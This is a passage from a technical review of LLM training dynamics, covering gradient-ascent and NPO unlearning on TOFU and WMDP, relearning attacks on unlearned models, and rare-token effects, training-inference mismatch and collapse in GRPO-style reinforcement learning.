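Their benchmark runs are even stronger evidence. They clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 1 and used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, so no step could explode. Gradient ascent still reduced model utility to zero when the model had to unlearn 5% or 10% of the authors, despite a penalty for changing its predictions on retained data. Collapse therefore doesn't require an explosion, which favours the account of Zhang and colleagues.

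The inverse-confidence account is partly right. Gradient ascent pushes much harder on tokens the model has already forgotten than on those it still predicts confidently.

### Damage to the retain set

The dot product is a special case of a measure that Wang and colleagues call the G-effect:

G = ∇(ordinary loss on some data) · ∇(unlearning loss)

A small step of size η changes the loss on those data by about −ηG, so a negative G-effect means the step makes predictions worse. A good method would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a zero or positive one on the retain set.

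Under gradient ascent, the two G-effects followed almost the same path. Before step 20, the forgetting could outweigh the damage to retained data. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40, when the damage equaled or exceeded the forgetting. Every other method tested also had a negative G-effect on the retain set overall, so each still needed a separate term to protect retained data.

The G-effect was much larger in the first third of the network's layers than in the middle or last third. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning distorts general knowledge stored in the early layers. But a layer with large gradients has a large G-effect whatever it stores, and AdamW rescales each weight's gradient before applying it. So the result shows where the gradients were large, which may not be where the model lost its knowledge.

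In later steps, the G-effect shrank towards zero in most of the network but stayed large in the output layer. Constant logit gradients would produce the large values in the output layer, because that layer's gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the layer's input. The layers below can receive much smaller gradients if the damaged network no longer passes them back.

### Growing weights

The logit gradient is bounded, but the gradient on the weights can still become very large, for a reason unrelated to 1/p. Backpropagation multiplies the logit gradient by the network's weights and activations, and gradient ascent makes these grow.

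*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that as gradient ascent drives the loss towards infinity, the logits must grow without limit. If the inputs to the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must become arbitrarily large. If the inputs are unbounded, the layer's gradient must become arbitrarily large at some steps.

The researchers observed such growth in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft. They trained low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices, ABᵀ, to each frozen weight matrix. The loss combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Within 1,000 steps, the gradients in the feedforward layers reached a length of about 10⁵.

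Their remedy keeps the loss unchanged but replaces ABᵀ with sin(ωABᵀ), applied to each entry, where ω is a constant. Every entry then stays between −1 and 1, however long gradient ascent continues. Gradients stayed between about 10 and 100. When the model had to forget 10% of TOFU, forget quality was 0.94 and model utility was 0.52, the same utility as before unlearning. Ordinary adapters scored about 10⁻¹⁵ on forget quality and 0.28 on utility.

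This result suggests that a constant push does little harm if the weights cannot follow it indefinitely. Boundedness is only part of the explanation, because replacing the sine with tanh, which is also bounded, gave a forget quality of only 0.34. The paper claims an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest earlier method, but its own table lists a forget quality of 0.79 for a rival method that maximises the model's uncertainty on the forget set.

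### A push that fades

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the loss instead. It takes the loss of direct preference optimisation and drops the preferred response, leaving

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

where π is the model's probability of the unwanted answer, π_ref is its probability before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. To find the weight function, write r for log(π/π_ref), so that (π/π_ref)^β is e^(βr). The derivative of the loss with respect to r is

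2e^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr)) = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

Since π_ref is fixed, the gradient of r is ∇ log π. NPO therefore multiplies the gradient ascent update by this weight, which starts at one and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches one and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the answer has become ten billion times less likely, so the ratio is 10⁻¹⁰. Raising the ratio to the power of β gives 0.1, and the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. With β at 0.5, the weight would be only 0.00002.

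For an answer of 40 tokens, a fall of that size only requires each token's probability to drop to 56% of its original value. NPO also gives every token in an answer the same weight, so when some tokens have become unlikely, it can reduce the weight on others that the model still predicts well.

The shrinking weight greatly slows the drift. Once the log-probability has fallen by a large amount d, the weight is about 2e^(−βd), so each step adds less to d than the one before. As a result, d grows like (1/β) · log(t), compared with t under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this for plain gradient descent. They trained the language models with AdamW, which partly offsets shrinkage that the gradients share, so their theorem doesn't guarantee the same slowdown there.

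### Weighting each token

Wang and colleagues tried two weights that act on single tokens. One is the NPO weight with token probabilities in place of answer probabilities. The other is p^α, which gives a gradient of p^α(1 − p) on the token's logit. This second weight works because it stops training from further lowering the probability of tokens the model has already forgotten, and they compare it to early stopping. They developed it to cancel inverse confidence, but inverse confidence was never the size of the update.

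Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, object to measuring progress against a frozen copy of the original model, which becomes less informative as training moves away from it. Their weight uses only the current probability:

β · p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β)

With β at one, this is just p, the same as the weight of Wang and colleagues with α at one.

The table compares the gradients on the logit of a token that had a probability of 0.99 before unlearning. The settings α = 5 and β = 4 are among those Wang and colleagues used for the token-level methods.

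| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO weight, β = 0.1 | NPO weight, β = 4 | p^α, α = 1 | p^α, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0002 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

With α at 5, the push has nearly vanished by the time the token's probability reaches one half.

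These weights select tokens by probability, which is a poor guide to whether a token carries the unwanted fact. In one TOFU answer, an author wins "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize". The token-level NPO weight was small on parts of the prize's name and relatively large on the word "his". Yang and colleagues give a more encouraging example from Harry Potter. Their method lowered the probability of "magical" in particular, while NPO spread the reduction more evenly over the passage.

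### Results on TOFU

In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, only NPO and its variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors in the dataset. At 10%, only NPO with a retain-set loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility, and as of 2024 no other method had succeeded at that level. NPO with the retain loss also passed 0.05 at 20% and 30%. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 when the two losses had equal weight. Weighting the retain loss five times as heavily raised forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55, and a factor of 12 did the same at 90%.

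In the 10% experiment, raising the weight of the retain loss from zero to two protected utility and also improved forget quality, probably because it kept the answers fluent and made them resemble those of a retrained model. NPO's success therefore depends on the positive updates from the retain loss as well as on negative updates that shrink as the unwanted answers become less likely.

Wang and colleagues later compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, adding a penalty for changing its predictions on retained data. The table shows their results for forgetting 5% of the authors. Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less help to reproduce the original answers.

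| Method | Extraction strength, retained | Extraction strength, forget set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training on replacement answers | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Token-level NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Weight of p⁵ | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

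The token-level weights removed more of the forget set than NPO did and kept far more of the rest. Extraction strength on the retained answers still fell by about 40%, but model utility did not fall.

The two measures of forgetting also gave different results for token-level NPO, which removed nearly all the extractable text but left forget quality no better than before. Extraction strength measures how much of the old answers a model still produces, while forget quality measures how closely it behaves like a model that never learned them.

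NPO fell far short of 0.05 here. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues reported each method's results at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. A developer could not identify that epoch without a retrained model. Another possible reason is that Wang and colleagues trained for five epochs instead of ten.

### Adding safe answers or a stopping point

Another approach is to give the model something else to learn. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) matches each example to be forgotten with several harmless ones, such as similar questions about authors the model should still remember, or replies of "I don't know". A smoothing rate sets how much the harmless examples count, and a rate of zero gives plain gradient ascent.

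With 1% of TOFU to forget, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, it only matched gradient ascent, at 0.007. The researchers compared nine nonzero rates on the benchmark itself, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, point out that NPO's push fades but never reaches zero. Their loss for each token in the forget set is

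max(0, τ · log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, V is the size of the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction between zero and one. The loss pushes the model to spread its probability more evenly. Once the entropy reaches τ · log V, the gradient is exactly zero. Before each forgetting step, the method also takes several ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair any damage.

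On Llama-3.2-1B, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on all three TOFU tasks. The score is the harmonic mean of model utility and two measures of how little the model reproduces the forgotten answers. PDU, which also treats performance on the retain set as a constraint, scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80. On the 3B model, PDU scored slightly higher than BLADE on the 5% and 10% tasks.

But the retrained model, which is supposed to be the ideal, scored only 0.66 when the target was 1%. It loses points because it guesses fluently and sometimes uses the same words as the true answer. A score of 0.80 therefore shows that the old answers were strongly suppressed, not that the model closely matches one that never saw them.

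### Does a fading push leave knowledge behind?

If gradient ascent stops early, the model might retain some of the knowledge even if it no longer gives the forgotten answers. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 20 examples from the forget set, then checking whether it had recovered the other forgotten answers.

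They also measured a margin for each model before this attack:

margin = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely other token)

The margin for each answer was measured at the position where the model was most uncertain. Across 14 methods and three sizes of Llama model, the average margin stayed above that of a retrained model in 41 of 42 cases. The exception was a model that had lost its general abilities. Methods that left the margin further above the retrained model's also tended to recover more, with rank correlations of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 for the three sizes.

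Yin and colleagues link this to fading updates. NPO's push on a token shrinks like p^β, so the retain loss eventually balances it and the margin stops falling. Their proof that the margin stops while still too high assumes that the retain loss keeps the correct tokens above a certain probability. Direct measurements alone established this conclusion in 34 of the 42 cases.

The comparison between methods doesn't support blaming the fade alone. The table shows ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the true answers, after the attack on Llama-3.2-1B. The last column adds the researchers' own remedy, an extra loss that lowers each token's margin until it is below its value in the retrained model.

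| Method | Does its push fade? | ROUGE-L after attack | With the added margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Yes | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | No | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Average of 14 methods | Mixed | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The method with the constant push recovered more than NPO did. Seven NPO variants designed to be more robust also recovered more than plain NPO, averaging 0.41.

A ROUGE-L of 0.41 is also weak evidence that the attack recovered the facts. In tables from Garg et al., Pang et al. and Toufikuzzaman et al., retrained models that had never seen the forget set scored roughly 0.4 on that set just by answering in the right style. The papers may compute the score slightly differently. A fair test would run the same attack on a retrained model.

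The added loss does lower recovery, but average model utility also fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11. One model whose ROUGE-L after the attack was only 0.03 had a utility of zero, so it may have resisted the attack only because it was damaged. The loss should have had almost no effect on a margin once it was one unit below its target, yet the margins ended up about 31 units below the retrained model's on average. The shared weights, or the original unlearning loss that was still running, probably caused the extra drop.

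How far a method lowers the margin therefore predicts recovery better than whether its push fades. A fading push may be one reason for stopping early, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

### Spurious "I don't know" answers

After unlearning, a model should ideally answer that it doesn't know the removed information. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding an option E, "I don't know", to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose E very often, which looks like an admission of ignorance.

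The researchers then replaced the text of option E with "I like the weather in California", and the models chose E about as often as before. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had been choosing E because unlearning had penalised the letters A to D as answers.

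The models' predictions for the first token had become extremely concentrated, often on a few rare or irrelevant tokens. Squeezing would also concentrate the predictions, but on tokens that were already likely. Movement of the hidden state could explain why rare tokens gained instead, just as it made "Yes" more likely when preference training pushed down "Never". In open-ended answers, models trained with NPO produced strings of repeated symbols.

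Training a model directly to answer "I don't know" causes the opposite problem. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained this way often refused open questions about the material it was meant to forget, but still chose many correct answers in multiple-choice tests. The TOFU results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since training on replacement answers made the original ones slightly easier to extract. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

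Even when another method had already removed the knowledge, a model with this further training often stopped refusing after a follow-up. It refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both times. Gu and colleagues instead trained the model so that its internal activations on forgotten topics matched those it has when it refuses. This raised the share of questions refused both times to 45%, and to 63% when they started from a different unlearned model. In multiple-choice tests, these models still chose "I don't know" only 7% and 9% of the time.

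## Do rare tokens destabilise reinforcement learning?

Rare tokens can dominate an update in reinforcement learning and slow the learning of likely tokens, but the evidence that they cause training to collapse is weaker. Some collapses begin with small errors in the software that samples text, and others with penalties on wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. Rare tokens contribute to both but are probably not the main cause.

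### How GRPO weights a token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, often eight or sixteen, and grades them. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in a response has the same advantage. If two of eight responses earn a reward of one and the rest earn zero, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

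Like proximal policy optimisation, GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage and by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. The ratio starts at one for each batch. Clipping sets the gradient to zero once the ratio rises above an upper limit for a rewarded token or falls below a lower limit for a penalised one. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a rewarded token sampled at a probability of 0.001 is clipped once it passes 0.0012, whereas one sampled at 0.9 is never clipped because its probability would have to pass 1.08.

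But the ratio of a penalised token's current probability to its old one has no upper limit. If updates to other tokens raise a penalised token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, and its gradient is 100 times larger than it would otherwise be. Softmax does not cancel this factor, because the small probability in the denominator is the old one. The optional penalty for drifting from a reference model contains another such factor, the reference probability divided by the current one.

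Each unlikely token is rare in on-policy samples, but there are many of them. Suppose that at every position one token has a probability of 0.99 and thousands of very unlikely tokens share the other 1%. A batch of 300,000 tokens would then contain about 3,000 unlikely ones. Before multiplying by the advantage, the gradients on the sampled tokens' own logits would total about 3,000 for the unlikely tokens and about 2,970 for the 297,000 likely ones, so 1% of the tokens would supply about half the total.

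### Rare tokens move confident ones

Yang and colleagues, who derived the (1 − p) bounds on the gradient, tested whether unlikely tokens dominate real updates. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the model must work out which islanders always tell the truth and which always lie. They sorted the sampled tokens into four probability bands and found that, averaged over ten batches, tokens in lower bands had larger gradients.

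The researchers then applied the gradients of one probability band at a time. Applying only the gradients of tokens below 0.25 changed probabilities across all four bands in nearly the same pattern as the full update. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than those tokens' own gradients did.

Much of the change in token probabilities was in the wrong direction. Tokens in a rewarded response should become more likely, but after a full update, slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75 had become more likely. The share that did was higher among less likely tokens.

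This shows strong interference, but two details make it weaker evidence of harm. The test used plain gradient descent, so the confident tokens' small gradients produced a small step, which the Adam optimiser would have enlarged. A token with a probability of 0.99 can also barely rise, so many of the movements in the wrong direction may have been tiny. Ordinary GRPO kept improving on these puzzles, though more slowly after the first pass through the data, so the experiment concerns inefficient learning more than instability.

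### Reweighting and isolating tokens

Yang and colleagues propose two remedies. Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

α · p + (1 − α)

where p is the token's probability. With α at 0.3, the setting for the puzzles, a token at 0.001 keeps 70% of its advantage and one at 0.99 keeps nearly all of it.

The second remedy, low-probability token isolation, splits each update in two without changing the advantages. It first updates the tokens with probabilities of 0.5 or less, then the rest. If the first stage wrongly lowers the probability of a rewarded, high-probability token, that token's gradient grows, so the second stage corrects it more strongly. Reversing the order gave worse results than ordinary GRPO did, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch.

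Yang and colleagues report that reweighting improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's puzzle performance by 35.9% over ordinary GRPO, isolation by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. These are relative gains. If GRPO's accuracy is 0.39, as a later paper reports for a 3B model on these puzzles, the three methods would reach about 0.53, 0.54 and 0.57. The gains were largest on puzzles with many islanders, where correct responses are scarce.

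Gains in mathematics were much smaller. After training on two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.0% and 39.8% with GRPO, compared with 40.0% and 41.1% with reweighting and 39.6% and 40.7% with isolation. Combining the methods did not help further. Reweighting also needed a different α for mathematics (0.1), and on the puzzles it could do worse than GRPO if α was poorly chosen.

The two remedies suggest that the order and mixture of updates matter more than the size of the rare tokens' gradients. Isolation helps even though it applies those gradients at full strength. Reweighting with α at 0.3 shrinks them only modestly. The gradient of a token with probability 0.001 is still about 70 times that of a token with probability 0.99, down from about 100 times.

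In *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping* (2025), Le, Bui and colleagues use a similar weight that rises with the token's probability. They argue that likely tokens in a solution tend to be operators, brackets and variable names, where one mistake can ruin the answer, while unlikely ones tend to be replaceable words. Their method, TR-GRPO, raised a 3B model's accuracy on the puzzles from 0.39 to 0.63 and its exact-match score on multi-step questions from 13.8 to 27.3. Gradient lengths also spiked less often, as expected from a weight that shrinks the largest gradients.

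When Le and colleagues reversed the weights so that unlikely tokens counted for more, the model did about as well as with ordinary GRPO. It should have done worse if dominance by rare tokens were the main problem. TR-GRPO also multiplies the ratio by its weight before clipping. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, even at the first step, any weight below 0.8 would remove the penalty on an unlikely token, and any weight above 1.2 would remove the reward on a likely one. Some of TR-GRPO's benefit may come from this clipping.

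Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, trace instability to far fewer tokens. These "spurious" tokens make up about 0.01% of the total, or 30 in a batch of 300,000. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) summarises this research and describes the main sources of instability as unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions, which resemble the confident conflicts in supervised fine-tuning. It credits other unlikely tokens with keeping the model's reasoning varied, so a weight based on probability alone treats harmful and useful tokens alike.

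### Two programs with different probabilities

Reinforcement learning usually runs the same model in two programs. A fast inference engine, such as vLLM, samples the responses, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the two programs can get different totals if they add the same numbers in a different order. The engine may also store numbers less precisely to save time. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so training that looks on-policy is slightly off-policy.

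Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, bound the difference. If no logit differs by more than a small amount ε, the gap between the two log-probabilities of a token is at most about

2ε(1 − p)

With ε at 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99, but it can reach 0.02 for a token with probability one in a million. Sampling also biases the errors, because the engine is more likely to pick a token when it overestimates that token's probability. The unlikely tokens in a batch are therefore disproportionately ones whose probability the engine has overestimated. These errors add up over a long response.

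Their remedy removes the least likely tokens from the vocabulary at each position. Both programs keep only tokens at least e⁻¹³ (about 1/440,000) times as likely as the most likely token, then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base with mathematical problems and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. They used RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each response with the others in its group. Without a correction, the gap between the two programs grew rapidly and training collapsed early. Pruning kept training stable. Pruning combined with masked importance sampling, which discards samples where this gap is too large, beat the uncorrected run's best score on the 2025 AIME competition by 26.55%.

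### Is the tail to blame?

The pruning experiment shows that the extreme tail can matter, but the bound does not explain why. The bound never exceeds 2ε, although the paper calls the tail a region of "unbounded divergence". A token with probability 0.1 can already have 90% of the maximum gap, so nothing in the formula singles out tokens with probabilities near one in a million.

The average effect of the mismatch also falls mostly on likelier tokens. Averaged over the engine's samples, the one-hot targets in the logit gradient become the engine's probabilities, which leaves

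engine's probability − trainer's probability

for each token. With ε at 0.01, this difference can reach 0.005 for a token at 0.5 but only about 0.00002 for one at 0.001. The unlikely token has a larger error in its log-probability, but the engine rarely samples it.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such a small difference does damage. The difference, multiplied by the average advantage at a position, becomes a steady drift. This drift pulls the trainer's predictions towards the engine's where a response is going well and pushes them away where it has gone wrong. The engine then loads the new weights and makes much the same errors again, so the drift continues.

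Score centring subtracts this average from each token's gradient. Li, Zhou and Lan compared it with importance sampling, which multiplies each gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, capped at two. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on the Countdown arithmetic task with two faulty samplers. One stored numbers in a low-precision, 8-bit format, and the other sampled from the model's initial weights throughout. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an accurate sampler.

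| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring repaired the damage from the 8-bit sampler without removing any tokens. The correction used the sampler's probabilities for only its 128 most likely tokens and assumed the rest had the same relative probabilities as in the trainer. The thousands of tokens beyond those 128 therefore seem to have contributed little to the damage, although where a few tokens have nearly all the probability, the 128 include very unlikely ones. The runs were short and the model was small, so errors in the probabilities of the least likely tokens might still matter in long responses from large models.

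The stale sampler did far more harm because its error grows. Each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler's old weights, which biases the next update more. Importance sampling can stop this feedback, but only until a few tokens with extreme probability ratios dominate the average.

In some models the mismatch has a heavy tail of its own. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio of the trainer's probability p to the engine's as

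p + (1 − p) · e^d

where d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. They found that the spread of d hardly depends on how confident the model is, but its effect on the ratio does. If d is one, the ratio is 1.02 for a token at 0.99 and 2.72 for a token at 0.001.

In an ordinary model, d stayed close to zero, but in mixture-of-experts models it was sometimes very large. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones are used. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) likewise found a small average gap in log-probability but gaps near 1.0 for a few extreme tokens.

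Yu and colleagues correct for this by capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), with λ at 2.3, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens. Their method had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained. On the smallest model, it scored 34.8%, compared with 31.0% with no correction and 8.9% with a tight fixed cap. The fixed cap truncated about as many tokens as their method, but mostly unlikely ones. Large errors on unlikely tokens are therefore a problem, but suppressing those tokens can give worse results than making no correction.

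Pruning may have worked partly because it keeps bizarre tokens out of the samples, a benefit unrelated to rounding. A single such token can derail the reasoning after it. If the pruned tokens together held one hundred-thousandth of the probability at each position, about 15% of 16,384-token responses would contain at least one without pruning. Testing pruning on a model whose two programs agree exactly would show how much of the benefit comes from cleaner text.

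### Penalising nearly correct answers

Negative updates cause the same problems in reinforcement learning as in preference training. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. For each of these questions, they trained the same starting model for one GRPO step and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers.

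Many correct answers barely became more likely, and some became less likely. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the likelihood of correct ones rose much more, several times as much in the worst cases. The most affected questions had answers marked wrong that were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token in such an answer, including the valid steps it shares with correct ones.

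The model had sampled all of these answers itself, so they were not especially unlikely. As in preference training, similarity explains the displacement better than low probability does.

Removing the penalties altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five benchmarks from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on tokens whose hidden states and prediction errors most resembled those in correct answers. In one wrong answer about prime numbers, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". The method raised the model's average to 41.9%. A 3B model's average rose from 33.9% to 36.3%, but its scores fell on two of the five benchmarks, and most of the gain came from one small competition set.

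### Collapse in search agents

A second paper by some of the same researchers, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), links displacement to training collapse. The team trained models to answer questions using a search engine, and GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models they tried.

In the most closely examined run, correct responses began to lose probability around step 60, while rewards were still rising. After about step 120, their probability dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a correct search, so GRPO was penalising a step that the model needed.

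Low probability contributes here too. Search results are unlike the model's own writing, and each round of searching lowered the probability of what the model wrote next. The paper identifies two conditions under which wrong responses lower the probability of correct ones: the two have similar hidden states, and the wrong responses have low probabilities, which make their prediction errors larger. As correct responses also become less likely, the errors grow, which the researchers describe as a "death spiral". The logit gradient is bounded, so it cannot explode on its own, but the ratios can, and the researchers list rising ratios as a step before the collapse.

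Adding a penalty stopped the collapse. The penalty applied whenever an action in a correct or neutral response became less likely, and only to the tokens that had lost probability. A weak penalty delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. The 7B base model's average score rose from 0.35, its best before collapse, to 0.48. This is good evidence that falling probabilities help cause the collapse, but it does not separate the effect of unlikely wrong responses from that of similar ones.

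Penalties on likely tokens may be even more destabilising. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on selected groups of tokens and identified penalties on likely tokens as a plausible source of severe instability. Penalising a likely token can shift a lot of probability to other tokens, whereas penalising an unlikely one tends to make text confident, repetitive or generic.

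### Squeezing and lost diversity

Squeezing should cause that second kind of failure, since penalising an unlikely token mostly raises the probability of the model's top choice. *SPS* tests whether GRPO narrows a model's range in this way by checking whether at least one of 128 sampled answers to a problem is correct. A model that has lost useful alternatives should do worse on this measure even if its typical answer improves.

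SPS alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates its own earlier responses, favouring the unlikely ones. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, averaged over the paper's five competition sets.

| Qwen2.5-Math model and number of training questions | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 3,000 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| 1.5B, 5,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
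| 1.5B, 10,000 | 40.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 3,000 | 34.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 34.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% |
| 7B, 10,000 | 34.7% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO narrowed the smaller model's range slightly but greatly widened the larger one's, so it does not always cause squeezing. The paper hypothesises that the smaller model started with more concentrated predictions, which would make squeezing stronger.

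The gains from SPS are also weak evidence that squeezing caused the losses. Each imitation phase lasted four steps, at one-thousandth of the learning rate used for reinforcement learning. If both phases used Adam, a whole imitation phase would have moved the weights less than one-hundredth as far as a single reinforcement learning step. Such a small change is unlikely to have shifted much probability, so chance or some other difference between the training runs may explain the higher scores.

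## When is the signal from rare outputs worth keeping?

The signal from an unlikely output is worth keeping when the output is a plausible alternative in its context, or when it is harmful and ordinary training has stopped sampling it. Studies that favour keeping the signal and studies that favour damping it mostly agree that near-impossible tokens are usually noise. They disagree about which penalties and which likely tokens can be left out of training.

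### Words that open a new line of reasoning

A model working on a mathematics problem sometimes writes "wait", "perhaps" or "however" where it would usually have continued with its current approach. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call such words "reasoning sparks" because they often begin a different approach. Training with GRPO gradually eliminated their low-probability uses. The words still appeared, but mostly where the model was already confident of them, and they no longer led to a different approach.

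When a model's outputs lose variety, a common remedy is to reward the model for high entropy. Here, that reward also raised the probability of words irrelevant to the solution, such as "cost" and "fine", and training collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

The researchers' method, Lp-Reg, separates sparks (useful exploratory words) from noise by comparing each token's probability with that of the most likely token. It discards tokens less than 2% as likely as the top token and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If the top token has a probability of 0.90, the cut-off is 0.018, so the method keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001. Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, the exploratory words were consistently more likely on average than the irrelevant ones, but any cut-off will misclassify some words.

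Lp-Reg then penalises the model for drifting from this filtered distribution. The penalty applies only when a sampled token passes the filter, belongs to a response with a negative advantage, and is among the least likely 1% of tokens in the batch (0.5% for the larger model). The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for on-policy training, using the best score from each run.

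| Method | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 57.5% | 50.7% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

With off-policy methods included, Lp-Reg led its nearest rival by 2.7 points on the 14B model and by about one point on the 32B model. A longer Lp-Reg run on the 32B model stayed stable for about 3,000 steps. The main comparison on that model covered only 800 steps, so it doesn't show how the other methods would have done if trained that long.

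Applying the penalty to the highest-entropy tokens instead did not help, and many of those tokens were formatting characters or routine terms such as "sqrt". Without the noise filter, entropy rose sharply and training collapsed. Protecting unlikely tokens in rewarded responses as well as penalised ones slowed learning.

It is less clear that Lp-Reg works by shielding the sparks. In on-policy training, its penalty raises the logit of a surviving token with probability p by

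p · (1/S − 1)

where S is the total probability of all the surviving tokens. If the discarded tokens total 1%, "wait" at 0.03 gets an upward push of 0.0003. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, GRPO pushes the same logit down by 0.56, about 1,900 times as hard. The benefit may therefore come from some indirect effect, or partly from variation between runs.

### Correct answers that training seldom samples

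Whole answers can disappear in the same way. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue that policy gradients under-train correct answers that start out unlikely, because the average push on an answer is proportional to its probability. When the model does sample such an answer, the update is large, although they describe these answers as getting "infrequent and small updates".

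GRPO gives more weight to correct responses when they are rare. A correct response has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, compared with 0.38 if seven are correct. But a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from a group with no correct response.

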